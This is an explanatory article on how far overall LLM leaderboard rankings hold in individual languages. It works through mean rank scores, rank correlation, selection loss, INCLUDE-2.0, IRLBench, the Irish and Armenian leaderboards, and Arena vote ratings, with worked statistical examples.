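The t-test is also less strict than it appears, because the ten runs all draw on the same 2,048 tweets. More runs give a more exact average for those tweets but cannot show how the model would do on others. If all the variation comes from redrawing the test set and two models label about 70% of the tweets correctly, a lead of 0.8 points over ten runs is significant. To be equally confident that the leading model would also win on a new set of tweets, a user would need a lead of about 2.4 points if the models' mistakes are unrelated, and less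 if they tend to fail on the same tweets, as models often do.

### How other models affect the score

A mean rank score also depends on the other models on the leaderboard, because they affect the standard deviation and may include a new best model. In the example, C is just ahead of A. If a model D joins with scores of 60 in sentiment and 40 in question answering, its very low question answering score raises the standard deviation in that task from 3.5 to about 20. A's deficit there becomes much smaller when measured in standard deviations. A's mean rank score improves from 1.93 to 1.16 and C's worsens from 1.88 to 2.08, so A moves ahead of C even though neither model's answers have changed.

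With only three models, adding one has an exaggerated effect. Nielsen and colleagues note that a new model's effect on the standard deviation disappears as the number of models grows, and they say the requirement of minimal change is only partly met. A new model that beats all the others still changes every score.

The Danish leaderboard shows how much scores can change within months. The first column of figures comes from the 2024 paper and the second from Nielsen's November 2024 slides.

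| Model | 2024 paper | November 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 1.24 | 1.16 |
| gpt-4-1106-preview | 1.25 | 1.20 |
| DanskGPT (Llama 3 70B) | 1.29 | 1.39 |
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 1.46 | 1.26 |

The model names refer to fixed versions, so the models had not changed. GPT-4o still overtook DanskGPT, a Danish version of Meta's Llama 3. The three new tasks are the most likely reason, since they include summarising and world knowledge, but new models on the leaderboard may also have contributed. Mean rank scores are comparable only if they come from the same leaderboard on the same date.

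### The 2024 leaderboards

All the models on the 2024 leaderboards have since had successors, but the results show how much a model's rank can vary between languages. In the table, gpt-4-0613 is the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and gpt-4-1106-preview is the November 2023 version, also known as GPT-4 Turbo.

| Language | Best encoder | gpt-4-0613 | gpt-4-1106-preview | gpt-4o-2024-05-13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
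| English | 1.09 | 1.44 | 1.54 | 1.64 |
| German | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.82 |
| Dutch | 1.42 | 1.69 | 1.98 | 2.14 |
| Norwegian | 1.12 | 1.49 | 1.62 | 1.67 |
| Swedish | 1.33 | 1.28 | 1.37 | 1.35 |
| Danish | 1.39 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| Icelandic | 1.33 | 1.79 | 1.34 | 1.43 |
| Faroese | 1.00 | 3.46 | 2.69 | 4.69 |

In Danish, gpt-4-0613 led the leaderboard. Its score of 1.24 means that, on average, it was 0.24 standard deviations behind the best model on each test, so it was not the best at everything. Its lead of 0.01 over gpt-4-1106-preview is too small to matter, and a Danish user could have chosen either. The choice did matter in Icelandic, where the newer gpt-4-1106-preview was ahead by 0.45.

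Encoders, which are far smaller than GPT-4, led in English, German, Dutch, Norwegian and Faroese, and were level with gpt-4-1106-preview in Icelandic. Nielsen and colleagues found no link between this pattern and how well resourced a language is. The tests explain part of it. In large and small languages alike, decoders did well at question answering but badly at named entity recognition and grammatical acceptability, so two of the four tasks suited encoders. None of the four required the model to write more than a few words, so decoders got no credit for being able to write longer text, which encoders can't do.

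English sentiment classification was an exception, with decoders clearly ahead of encoders. Nielsen and colleagues suspect that the test was too easy or that its answers were in the decoders' training data. One of the better-scoring models was trained on a collection that includes this test. If such leaks are more common in English, English leaderboards will overstate some models' ability more than leaderboards in small languages do.

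The top model in Swedish was a version of Llama 3 8B from AI Sweden, the country's national AI centre. It scored 1.07 in Swedish and 1.44 in Danish, but 2.82 in Norwegian, behind Meta's Llama 3 8B at 2.45. Nielsen had found transfer among the three languages in 2023, but this did not guarantee that a model adapted to one would do well in the others.

### OpenAI's work with Iceland

gpt-4-1106-preview scored worse than gpt-4-0613 in English, German, Dutch, Norwegian and Swedish and the same in Danish, but in Icelandic the score improved from 1.79 to 1.34. In 2023 OpenAI was working with Iceland's government on using GPT-4 to help preserve the language, and Nielsen and colleagues speculate that this led to the improvement.

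They call Icelandic the only language with a significant improvement, but in their Faroese results the score improved even more, from 3.46 to 2.69 (lower is better). This could support their explanation, because Faroese is closely related to Icelandic and may also have benefited from the Icelandic training. But GPT-4o, which came out later, scored 4.69 in Faroese, worse than even GPT-3.5 Turbo's 4.23. Either the newer model had lost the benefit or the Faroese scores are too erratic to support any explanation. Only OpenAI could find out which, by testing versions of the model with and without the Icelandic training.

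The Icelandic company Miðeind paid for the tests of GPT-4 Turbo in Icelandic and Faroese, according to EuroEval's package page. Google and OpenAI have also donated credits for running models. A program marks the answers, so this support can hardly change a score, but it may affect which models appear on a leaderboard.

### When a language lacks tests

The Faroese scores are hard to interpret partly because in 2024 they came from only two tests, named entity recognition and grammatical acceptability, the tasks at which decoders were weakest. Faroese had no sentiment or question-answering test. An invented example shows how this affects a comparison between an encoder and a decoder. The figures are rank scores, so lower is better.

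| | Named entities | Acceptability | Sentiment | Question answering | Average of all four | Average of the first two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 1.65 | 1.10 |
| Decoder | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.70 | 2.25 |

The two models are practically level across all four tests, but the encoder appears far better when only the two tests available in Faroese are counted, even though neither model's ability has changed. FoBERT, a real encoder, had a perfect 1.00 and was the best at finding names and spotting corrupted sentences in Faroese. It led GPT-4 by a large margin on those tasks, but the leaderboard did not show which model would be better at answering questions about a Faroese text.

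Faroese coverage has since improved. EuroEval's 2025 release notes mention a Faroese sentiment test, FoSent, and imply that Faroese had an official reading test by July of that year. A score that includes these tests is not comparable with the 2024 figures.

The models on the Faroese leaderboard were all tested on the same two benchmarks. A ranking can also go wrong when models are scored on different tests, as can happen on the leaderboard described in Eesti Keele Instituut's *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*. The institute, Estonia's national centre for the study of Estonian, uses six benchmarks covering language, knowledge, alignment and safety. A model's overall score is the plain average of its available benchmark results, with no penalty for missing ones.

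Suppose that three of the six benchmarks are easy and three are hard, and that model B has run only the easy ones.

| | Easy 1 | Easy 2 | Easy 3 | Hard 1 | Hard 2 | Hard 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 85 | 80 | 60 | 50 | 45 | 68.3 |
| Model B | 85 | 80 | 75 | – | – | – | 80.0 |

Model A beats model B by 5 points on every benchmark both were tested on, but B's score in the ranking is almost 12 points higher. Users can avoid this mistake with the data Eesti Keele Instituut publishes, which include the number of benchmarks each model was tested on. They can leave out models with fewer than six, or compare two models only on the benchmarks they share.

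The plain average lets a new model appear on the leaderboard before anyone has run all the tests, which is useful when models come out every few weeks. The mean rank score requires a result for every model on every test. But in the Estonian average, as in any mean score, the benchmarks with the widest spread of scores have the most influence on the order, even among models tested on all six.

### Can one number describe ability in a language?

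Any combined score rests on the assumption that the tests measure something in common. If a model that is good at Danish sentiment were no more likely than others to be good at Danish grammar, an average of the two scores would describe neither ability. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) provides the best evidence for this assumption. The study scored 83 models on eight Danish tests of knowledge, understanding and writing, then used factor analysis, which estimates how much of the variation in several scores a single underlying quantity could explain.

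The study's abstract reports that one factor explained 95% of the variation, while a table in the paper gives 93%. Principal component analysis, a related method, put the share at 75%. Even by the lowest figure, models that did well on one Danish test usually did well on the others, so a single ranking for Danish is a sensible summary of the results. The combined score also correlated at 0.8 with people's votes on the models' answers, compared with 0.5 for English benchmarks. A small set of Danish tests would therefore have been a better guide for a Danish user than a large set of English ones.

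One factor is likely to explain most of the variation in scores when models differ greatly in overall ability. If children and university students sat the same eight exams, nearly every exam would rank the students above the children, but the order among the students would depend on the subject. The 83 models in the Danish study differ widely in strength, like the mixed group, while three frontier models are more like the students alone. Burkert and colleagues' tests of newer models found a correlation of 0.63 between translation and grammar, which also suggests that the task can matter a good deal.

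The Danish study found that two factors, rather than one, were needed to explain ScandEval's results as a whole. This may be partly because encoders do well at named entity recognition and badly at question answering, while decoders do the opposite. Users of a leaderboard that ranks both should therefore compare models within each type before giving much weight to the combined score.

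## Whether an overall ranking holds in a single language

In a language with no leaderboard of its own, most models may keep their places from an overall ranking even if the top model is no longer the best. Judging how well the ranking holds therefore requires measuring both how much the order of the models changes and how much performance a user loses by choosing the top-ranked model instead of the best one for that language.

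### Rank correlation and selection loss

The formula for Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, is

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)),

where *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings and *n* is the number of models.

Suppose ten models rank 1 to 10 overall. In Faroese, the first drops to third, the second and third each move up one place, and the other seven stay where they are. The rank differences are 2, 1 and 1, and their squares add up to 6, so Spearman's ρ = 1 − 36/990 = 0.96. The rankings look almost identical, but a user who chose the top model overall has only the third-best model for Faroese.

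Adding weak models to the list raises ρ further. With 23 models, the same change at the top gives a ρ of 0.997, and reversing the order of the first four gives 0.99. Someone choosing between those four therefore learns almost nothing from a correlation this high.

How much a wrong choice matters depends on the models' scores. Selection loss is the difference, in a given language, between the best model's score and the score of the model chosen from the overall ranking. The table shows two sets of invented Faroese scores for the first three models. The other seven models score below 65 in both sets.

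| | Overall rank | Rank in Faroese | Score, close race | Score, wide gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 3 | 80.0 | 70.0 |
| Model B | 2 | 1 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Model C | 3 | 2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Selection loss | | | 1.0 | 12.0 |

The correlation is 0.96 both times, but the user loses 1 point in the close race and 12 points in the other case.

Measured selection losses tend to be too large because the highest of many scores usually reflects luck as well as ability. Luck matters more when the test is short or the models are close in ability.

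### Exam questions in 91 languages

*INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) compares an overall ranking with a separate ranking for each of 91 languages, 32 of them African. It has more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions from 86 countries, taken from school and university exams and from tests for professional certificates and licences, such as driving tests. Native speakers checked the questions. The number per language ranges from 130 in Slovak to 24,102 in Persian.

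In the earlier *INCLUDE* (2024), labels for regional knowledge applied to whole exam topics. In the new version, GPT-5.5 labelled each question as one of four kinds:

- Region-agnostic: the answer is the same everywhere, as in mathematics or physics.
- Region-conditional: the answer depends on a country's rules, such as its speed limits or voting age.
- Region-anchored: the question concerns a fact about a place that international reference works record, such as a capital or a major war.
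- Region-embedded: the question concerns a fact known mainly from local sources, such as the name of a folk instrument or a regional dish.

On a sample of 100 questions, two human annotators chose the same label 76% of the time, and GPT-5.5 agreed with them 79.5% of the time on average. The boundaries between labels are unclear, but GPT-5.5 seems to apply the labels about as consistently as people do.

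The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the original languages for four of the 23 models. Each figure is a macro-average over languages.

| Kind of question | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region-agnostic | 81.1 | 78.7 | 77.0 | 70.9 |
| Region-conditional | 77.7 | 76.2 | 75.9 | 66.5 |
| Region-anchored | 86.4 | 86.1 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
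| Region-embedded | 75.2 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 57.0 |
| All questions | 79.7 | 77.5 | 74.5 | 67.3 |

The choice of model matters most for local knowledge. Gemini leads Claude by 3 points on well-documented facts about a place and by 8 on facts from local sources. All four commercial models tested beat every open-weight model overall, and Gemma 4 was the best open-weight model. The order at the top is less certain because the researchers ran GPT-5.5 at low reasoning effort, which may explain part of its 2.2-point gap behind Gemini.

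### Where the winner changes

Rankings in single languages mostly resembled the overall ranking. The median correlation was 0.952, about what you would get if each of the 23 models moved two places. The mean was lower, at 0.859, because a few languages had very low correlations.

Gemini 3.5 Flash ranked first overall and in 55 languages, but another model beat it in the other 36. The table gives the five languages with the lowest correlations, followed by four others in which the winner changed.

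| Language | Questions | ρ | Best model | Its score | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Selection loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oromo | 993 | 0.007 | Gemma 3 4B | 27.0 | 23.3 | 3.7 |
| Tangale | 273 | 0.166 | Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 25.3 | 8.8 |
| Maithili | 245 | 0.380 | Gemma 3 12B | 47.1 | 37.1 | 9.9 |
| Jju | 599 | 0.390 | Mistral 7B | 34.4 | 29.5 | 4.8 |
| Ewe | 350 | 0.458 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 45.1 | 45.1 | 0 |
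| Idoma | 642 | 0.626 | GPT-5.5 | 47.0 | 42.7 | 4.4 |
| Turkish | 2,765 | 0.983 | GPT-5.5 | 94.8 | 94.3 | 0.5 |
| Azerbaijani | 6,143 | 0.986 | GPT-5.5 | 83.9 | 83.0 | 0.9 |
| Kannada | 541 | 0.988 | GPT-5.5 | 78.4 | 78.2 | 0.2 |

The correlation is a poor guide to whether the overall winner also comes first in a given language. The winner changed in five of the ten languages with the lowest correlations and in four of the ten with the highest. Where it changed, the overall winner trailed the language's best model by at least 3.7 points in the first group and by less than 1 point in the second.

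The Oromo result is best ignored. Each question has four options, so guessing yields about 25%, and neither 27.0% nor 23.3% is distinguishable from that. If 23 models all guessed at random on 993 questions, the highest score would average about 27.7%, which is more than the best model achieved. A correlation of 0.007 is what one would expect between the overall ranking and a random order. The result therefore doesn't show that Gemma 3 4B, a small model from 2025, is the best choice for Oromo.

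Faulty questions may explain some of the other odd results. In Galician, which is closely related to Portuguese, the best of the 23 models scored 31.7%. In Dagbani, a language of Ghana with far less text, the best score was 56.0%. A wrong answer key seems a likelier reason for the low Galician score than a harder exam. A small model like Mistral 7B could also come first in Tangale and Jju, two languages of Nigeria, without understanding them, if it tends to choose the answer letter that is most often correct.

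To check which of the 36 changes were more than chance, Romanou and colleagues resampled the questions in each language many times and counted a change only if the local winner beat Gemini in a significant share of the samples. Eight languages passed. They write in their appendix that all 36 changes passed, but that must be a mistake, because the 36 include Kannada, where GPT-5.5 led by one question out of 541.

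The true number may be lower than eight, because the researchers mention no correction for making 91 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, 91 comparisons between equally good models would produce four or five false positives. The number could be higher here because Gemini's rival in each language is the best of 22 other models. A simple correction would lower the threshold to about 0.05%. In Tangale, Mistral led by 24 questions out of 273. If the two models' answers are independent, chance alone would produce such a lead about 1% of the time, which is too often to meet the corrected threshold.

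But the test must also have missed some real changes, because with only 250 questions per language it would usually fail to detect a true lead of 5 points. The true number of languages in which Gemini 3.5 Flash is not the best model could therefore be smaller or larger than eight.

### Weak language or missing knowledge

If a model gets a question about Ghanaian customs wrong in Twi, it may have misunderstood the Twi or it may lack knowledge of the custom. To separate the two, Romanou and colleagues had GPT-5.5 translate every question into English and ran all the models on both versions. A model that is right only in English has the knowledge but has trouble with the original language, while one that is wrong in both probably lacks the knowledge.

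A question is "knowledge-dark" if the models as a group do no better than guessing in either version. Among questions about facts tied to a place, 13.6% are knowledge-dark. The share is 34.2% for Ghana and 30.0% for Nigeria, so the missing knowledge is concentrated in a few countries.

Those questions may not all reflect missing knowledge. Models that know nothing about a topic should be right about 25% of the time by guessing. On nearly half of Ghana's knowledge-dark questions, they did significantly worse than that, so something probably steered them away from the option marked correct. Many models may share a misconception, or the answer key may be wrong.

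When models answered a question correctly only in English, the main obstacle was the language itself. Of the questions with regional content that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in English, it got 57.5% wrong in the original language. For region-agnostic questions, such as those on mathematics, it got 54.2% wrong. Only the 3.3-point difference can come from a special difficulty with regional facts, and no model had a difference above 5.8 points.

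Frontier models, by contrast, do better in the original language than in English. The next table gives each model's score in the original languages minus its score on the English translations.

| Model | Region-agnostic | Region-embedded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +5.6 | +11.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | +2.7 | +9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −1.1 | +6.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +1.0 | +6.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −1.2 | +6.0 |
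| Llama 3.1 8B | −16.3 | −5.9 |

One explanation is that a model retrieves a fact more easily when the question is in the same language as the training texts that contained it. If the only texts about a Ghanaian drum are in Twi, a question in Twi resembles them more than its English translation does. The table supports this, because the advantage of the original language is 5 to 8 points larger for region-embedded questions than for region-agnostic ones in all four commercial models.

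Translation errors could produce much the same pattern. Nobody fully checked GPT-5.5's translations, and the names of dishes and dances are hard to translate. Some questions also make little sense in English. Language and linguistics is the largest subject in the benchmark, with 28,000 questions, and a question about the spelling of a Kazakh word may have no useful English version. Gemini's advantage of 5.6 points on region-agnostic questions can't come from local sources, so translation probably accounts for some of the difference. Human translations of a few hundred questions would show how much.

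Romanou and colleagues compared asking in the original language with asking in English, testing each commercial model separately in each language. Of 210 significant results, 208 favoured the original language. Among the open-weight models, 674 of 855 favoured English. A smaller model usually loses more by understanding the original language badly than it gains from being asked in the language of the sources.

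The English versions also produced a different overall winner. GPT-5.5 scored 71.3% to Gemini's 71.2%, perhaps helped by having written the translations. Rankings in single languages matched the overall ranking even more closely than in the original versions, with a median correlation of 0.970. But GPT-5.5 came first in only 28 of the 91 languages, whereas Gemini had come first in 55 in the original versions. With an overall lead of 0.1 points, first place was nearly a matter of chance. A user who had picked GPT-5.5 based on the English results would have lost at least 2.2 points on average in the original languages.

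A ranking for one language can still hide differences between countries. In Spanish, the advantage of asking in the original language was 1.2 points larger than average for questions about Cuba and 1.8 points smaller for questions about Uruguay.

### The same exam in Irish and English

Because the questions in INCLUDE-2.0 differ from language to language, its scores can't show how much a model's performance drops from English to Irish. *IRLBench* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses questions from the Leaving Certificate, Ireland's final school exam, which pupils can sit in either language. It has 850 questions from the 2024 exams in 12 subjects, each in an English and an Irish version. Models write out their answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marks each one right or wrong using the official marking scheme.

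| Model | English | Irish |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.4 | 46.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 63.0 | 39.7 |
| Aya Vision 32B | 48.4 | 2.3 |
| Aya Vision 8B | 38.6 | 0.4 |

The six models rank in the same order in English and Irish, except that the top two swap places (ρ = 0.94). A user who chose o4-mini for its English score would have a selection loss of 58.4 − 55.8 = 2.6 points in Irish. In their abstract, Tran and colleagues give 55.8% as the Irish result of "the best-performing model", meaning the best in English.

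GPT-4.1's 2.6-point lead in Irish could be chance. Tran and colleagues calculated confidence intervals for each model's drop from English to Irish, but not for the gaps between models. The interval for GPT-4.1's 12.9-point drop ran from 4.9 to 20.4, so a 2.6-point lead is well within the uncertainty. They also recomputed the rankings 100 times on random parts of the test and found an average correlation of 0.985, but an average that high is possible even if two neighbouring models changed places in a quarter of the draws. The results do show that o4-mini's clear lead in English was gone in Irish.

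A better reason to prefer GPT-4.1 was that it answered Irish questions in Irish 87% of the time, while every other model did so less than 80% of the time. The accuracy scores do not include this, because the researchers measured the language of the answers separately.

The prompting method made more difference than the choice between these two models. When GPT-4.1 translated each Irish question into English, answered it and translated the answer back, its accuracy rose from 58.4% to 66.0%. Beibitkhan found no such benefit for leading models in Kazakh and Mongolian, probably because the models he tested were newer and many could reason in English before answering, whereas GPT-4.1 starts its answer immediately.

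### Gemini 3 Flash ahead of Gemini 3 Pro

All six models in that comparison now have successors, and newer models appear on a public leaderboard that includes IRLBench. Údarás na Gaeltachta (2026), the state agency for Ireland's Irish-speaking districts, launched the leaderboard on 2 June 2026 with University College Cork and the University of Limerick. A project page at University College Cork lists the other four tests: IrishQA (multiple-choice questions), Irish-BLiMP (pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar), IrishMultiJail (safety) and Irish GDPval (general proficiency).

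Google's Gemini 3 Flash ranked first when the Irish-language leaderboard launched, with GPT-5 second. Four more models were added in June, according to Údarás na Gaeltachta's *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026). Gemini 3 Flash stayed first, ahead of the larger and more expensive Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash was also in the top three, and Claude Opus 4.8 and the open-weight GLM 5.2 took the next two places. GPT-5 fell to sixth only because all four new models ranked above it.

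The two announcements give rankings but no scores, margins or estimates of uncertainty, so Gemini 3 Flash could be ahead of Pro by 10 points or by 0.1. If the leaderboard uses the same judge for IRLBench as Tran and colleagues did, a Gemini model is grading other Gemini models' answers. Any resulting bias is unlikely to fully explain Google's lead, because in *Qomhrá* (2025), a paper on an Irish-English language model, Irish speakers ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro's Irish above that of the other leading closed models.

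*ArmBench-LLM 1.0* (2026) reports a similar result for Armenian in more detail. Metric AI Lab, a research group in Yerevan, published it in April. The benchmark covers classification, multiple-choice questions, grammar correction, restoring missing spaces, summarising, translation and reading. It also includes Armenian university entrance exams and a translated part of MMLU-Pro, an English knowledge test. The table gives the average scores of four models and what it cost to run them.

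| Model | Average score | Cost of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.6350 | $3.28 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.6171 | $160.20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.6071 | $16.49 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.6037 | $2.71 |

Gemini 3 Flash came first and GPT-5.2 Pro second, so Gemini 3 Pro must have been at least 1.8 points behind Flash. Metric AI Lab gives no estimate of uncertainty for the averages, and a lead of that size could come from a few dozen questions or from one task with widely spread scores. Although Gemini 3 Pro had a lower average than Flash, it had the highest score of any model in Armenian history, 14.5 out of 20. Flash had the highest in Armenian literature, 12.5.

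The leaderboard also ranks only the models that stayed in the comparison. Metric AI Lab left out Claude 4.5 and 4.6 because their results were inconsistent, so the leaderboard doesn't show that Gemini 3 Flash is better at Armenian than these newer Claude models. Grok 4.20 had similar problems when the testers ran it through xAI's programming interface, though not on the Grok website. These problems are a warning for anyone who wants to build a service on those models, since a service would normally use the programming interface too.

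Flash's lower price is a stronger reason to choose it than its lead in scores. GPT-5.2 Pro cost almost 50 times as much to run, which for most users would be worthwhile only if the difference in scores were many times larger than its uncertainty.

### Does a larger model help?

Údarás na Gaeltachta suggests, based on the Irish results, that whatever improves a larger model in English "may be at the cost of performance" in languages like Irish. Metric AI Lab draws a narrower conclusion, that global rankings are not enough to tell which model is better for Armenian.

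Comparing Gemini 3 Flash with Gemini 3 Pro is a poor test of the effect of size. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) states that Flash was built on Pro and is the less capable of the two, but it gives no sizes. Flash came out a month later and may have been trained differently after the main run. If that later training included more Irish and Armenian, or did less damage to what the model already knew, Flash could outperform Pro whatever its size.

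The two models are also nearly level in overall rankings. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Flash* (2025) gives Flash 71 on its index, 2 points behind Pro, and the highest accuracy of any model on a test of factual knowledge. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Flash* gives Flash 152 and Pro 153 on another index, which combines many benchmarks. Even in English, Flash was ahead on some tests. It solved 75% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 73% for Pro, but scored 89% on the science questions in GPQA Diamond, compared with Pro's 93%. When two models are this close, small differences in the tests can change their order in any language.

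In the previous generation, the gap between the larger and smaller models was wider, and the larger model also did better in low-resource languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 11 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash on UBC NLP's African leaderboard. On MMLU-Pro questions machine-translated into Armenian, Pro scored 82.4% and Flash 75.2%, according to Metric AI Lab's *Armenian Unified Test Exams*.

Open-weight models allow a cleaner comparison because their developers publish the models' sizes. The figures below are Romanou and colleagues' averages for the Gemma 3 family across all 91 languages.

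| Model | Original languages | English translations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 45.1 | 50.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 59.9 | 60.7 |

Here a larger model is clearly better in the original languages, and the gap to English almost disappears. The gap may not shrink this way in other model families. Across all the open-weight models, Romanou and colleagues found that accuracy on region-agnostic questions rose with size, but they found no reliable evidence that the gap to English narrowed.

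Accuracy in Swahili also rises with model size. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested whether models have the knowledge of language needed to teach children to read, with about 135 questions each in English and Swahili. The leading models scored above 90%, but accuracy fell steeply among mid-sized and smaller ones. Fewer models reached any given score in Swahili than in English. A school with poor internet access needs a small model that runs offline, so it has fewer accurate models to choose from in Swahili than in English.

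The gap between a model's scores in English and in other languages can grow without its performance in those languages getting worse. In *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026) compared the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models on a short version of MMLU-ProX. The average gap grew from 2.7 points with 1 billion parameters to 6.4 with 27 billion, but the small model had little English ability to carry over to other languages.

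To correct for this, the researchers compared individual questions. They asked each one ten times in every language and fitted a line to the results. A slope of 0.77 means that if a model always answers a question correctly in English, it answers it correctly about 77% of the time in other languages. The slope rose from 0.58 for the small model to 0.77 for the large one. The larger model was better in the other languages and kept more of its English performance in them, even though its gap in points was larger.

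The Irish and Armenian leaderboards thus support only the narrow claim that a model's small lead in English over another model of the same family may not hold in a small language. They do not support the broader claim that larger models do worse in such languages. Údarás na Gaeltachta's other example, that Claude 3.7 seemed to do worse than Claude 3.5 on many Irish tasks, concerns a newer version rather than a larger one, and resembles the drops for newer models on the African leaderboard.

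### How much of the order carries over

Overall rankings are of some use in choosing a model for a small language, at least for most of the languages tested. Bajpai and colleagues tested 20 models, from Gemma 3 1B to Claude Opus 4.7, on three benchmarks of reasoning and factual knowledge. Accuracy in the original language of the questions, usually English, accounted for more than 94% of the variation in the models' accuracy in other languages.

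As with the Danish tests, part of that close fit comes from the mixture of weak and strong models. An overall ranking can reliably help a user avoid the weakest models, which matters a lot because the best and worst models in INCLUDE-2.0 are 45 points apart. It is much less useful for choosing among the four commercial models at the top, which are within 10 points of one another.

The correlation with English can also be high for one measure of performance and low for another. *SEATauBench* (2026) tested agents (models that use software tools to carry out a user's requests) in Chinese and several Southeast Asian languages. Success on a single attempt in English correlated at 0.90 to 0.96 with success in the other languages. For reliability over repeated attempts, the correlation with English fell to 0.49 in Thai. Results in Filipino predicted results in the other languages better than English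 results did, with correlations of at least 0.85 even for reliability. These figures are rough because they come from only three models in three areas of work, but they suggest that a leaderboard in a neighbouring language may be more useful than an English one.

An overall ranking is a less reliable guide to performance in a single language in two cases. The first is languages like Oromo, where no model in INCLUDE-2.0 did better than guessing, so there was no local order for the ranking to predict. The second is models adapted to one language, which may improve in that language while getting worse in English. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) studied models trained further on Basque and found no significant correlation between their average English scores and Basque speakers' preferences.

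There is much better support for the weaker claim that users should not trust a ranking's first place. The winner changed in 36 of 91 languages in INCLUDE-2.0, between English and Irish in IRLBench, and between Danish and Icelandic on the 2024 ScandEval leaderboards. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) found that in users' votes, too, the same model can be near the top in one language and far from it in another. But many of these changes are too small to matter. Romanou and colleagues list the scores for nine of the languages with a new winner. Four of these have a selection loss below 1 point, and several of the larger losses come from test sets with few questions or scores close to guessing.

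Gemini 3.5 Flash, which ranked first overall, was still the best single guess for someone with no results in their own language. It won in 55 of the 91 languages, so no other model can have won in more than 36. On the English translations, GPT-5.5 led by 0.1 points but won in only 28 languages. Another model may well have won in more, so that lead did not show that GPT-5.5 was the best guess.

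## What human votes show in different languages

Exam scores like those in INCLUDE-2.0 are a poor guide to whether a model writes a good letter in Thai. In an arena, people judge such writing directly. They compare two anonymous models' answers to their own requests and vote for the better one, "tie" or "both bad". If speakers of different languages prefer different models, a ranking computed from everyone's votes may be wrong for some of those speakers.

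### From votes to ratings

The best-known arena began as Chatbot Arena, became LMArena and now goes by Arena. *Chatbot Arena*, the paper that introduced it, reports more than 240,000 votes. To turn votes into a ranking, arenas usually use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single strength. The chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths. Arenas express the strengths on the Elo scale, known from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. With a lead of *d* points, a model's chance of winning a vote is

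*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Suppose model A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 70 of 100 against C. A's odds against B are 60 to 40, or 1.5, which corresponds to a lead of 70 points. B's odds against C are 2.33, a lead of 147 points. A therefore leads C by about 218 points and should win 78% of votes against it, even though no votes have compared the two directly. If voters did compare them and split evenly, no ratings would fit all three results. The program would then find the ratings that make the whole set of votes most likely.

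Only differences between ratings matter. LMArena (2025) keeps the scale steady by fixing an old model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points and rating all others relative to it.

Small leads take many votes to establish. A 50-point lead means winning 57% of votes, and an 80% chance of detecting it takes about 380 direct votes between the two models. A 20-point lead takes about 2,400. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) found that removing a few votes can change the order of the top models, even in a large arena. A benchmark also gives every model the same questions, while users' prompts in an arena almost never recur across pairs of models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*.

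### A separate ranking for each language

In *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, Moondra, Lanka and colleagues argue that Arena's single ranking hides strong disagreement between languages. They used 89,193 decisive votes and 19,375 ties from April to July 2025, covering 52 models and 116 languages. Besides a global ranking, they fitted 388 rankings to smaller groups of at least 50 votes each, divided by language, language family, type of task, or a combination of these.

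The global ranking gave the actual winner at least a 70% chance in only about a tenth of the votes. Rankings for single languages and language families fitted the votes in those languages much better. The top five models in the global ranking moved by 5 to 14 places on average in the family rankings. Grok 4 ranked third globally but last of the 52 models in the Afro-Asiatic family, which includes Arabic, Hausa, Somali and Oromo.

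Two of the paper's most striking figures do not support its argument as stated. The abstract describes the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, with win probabilities of at most 0.53. Moondra and colleagues got 0.53 by converting a 50-point gap between first and fiftieth place on Arena's website in May 2026 with a formula that uses *e* (about 2.72) instead of 10.

| Gap in points | Chance of winning, standard Elo formula | Chance of winning, formula with *e* |
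|---|---|---|
| 50 | 57% | 53% |
| 100 | 64% | 56% |
| 268 | 82% | 66% |
| 400 | 91% | 73% |

The standard formula gives 0.57. It also seems to be the right one for their data. The global ranking spans only 277 points, so with the other formula no model could have reached the 70% chance of winning that the ranking gave to a tenth of the winners. In their own ranking of the 52 models, first and fiftieth place are 268 points apart, so the top model should beat the fiftieth in about 82% of decisive votes.

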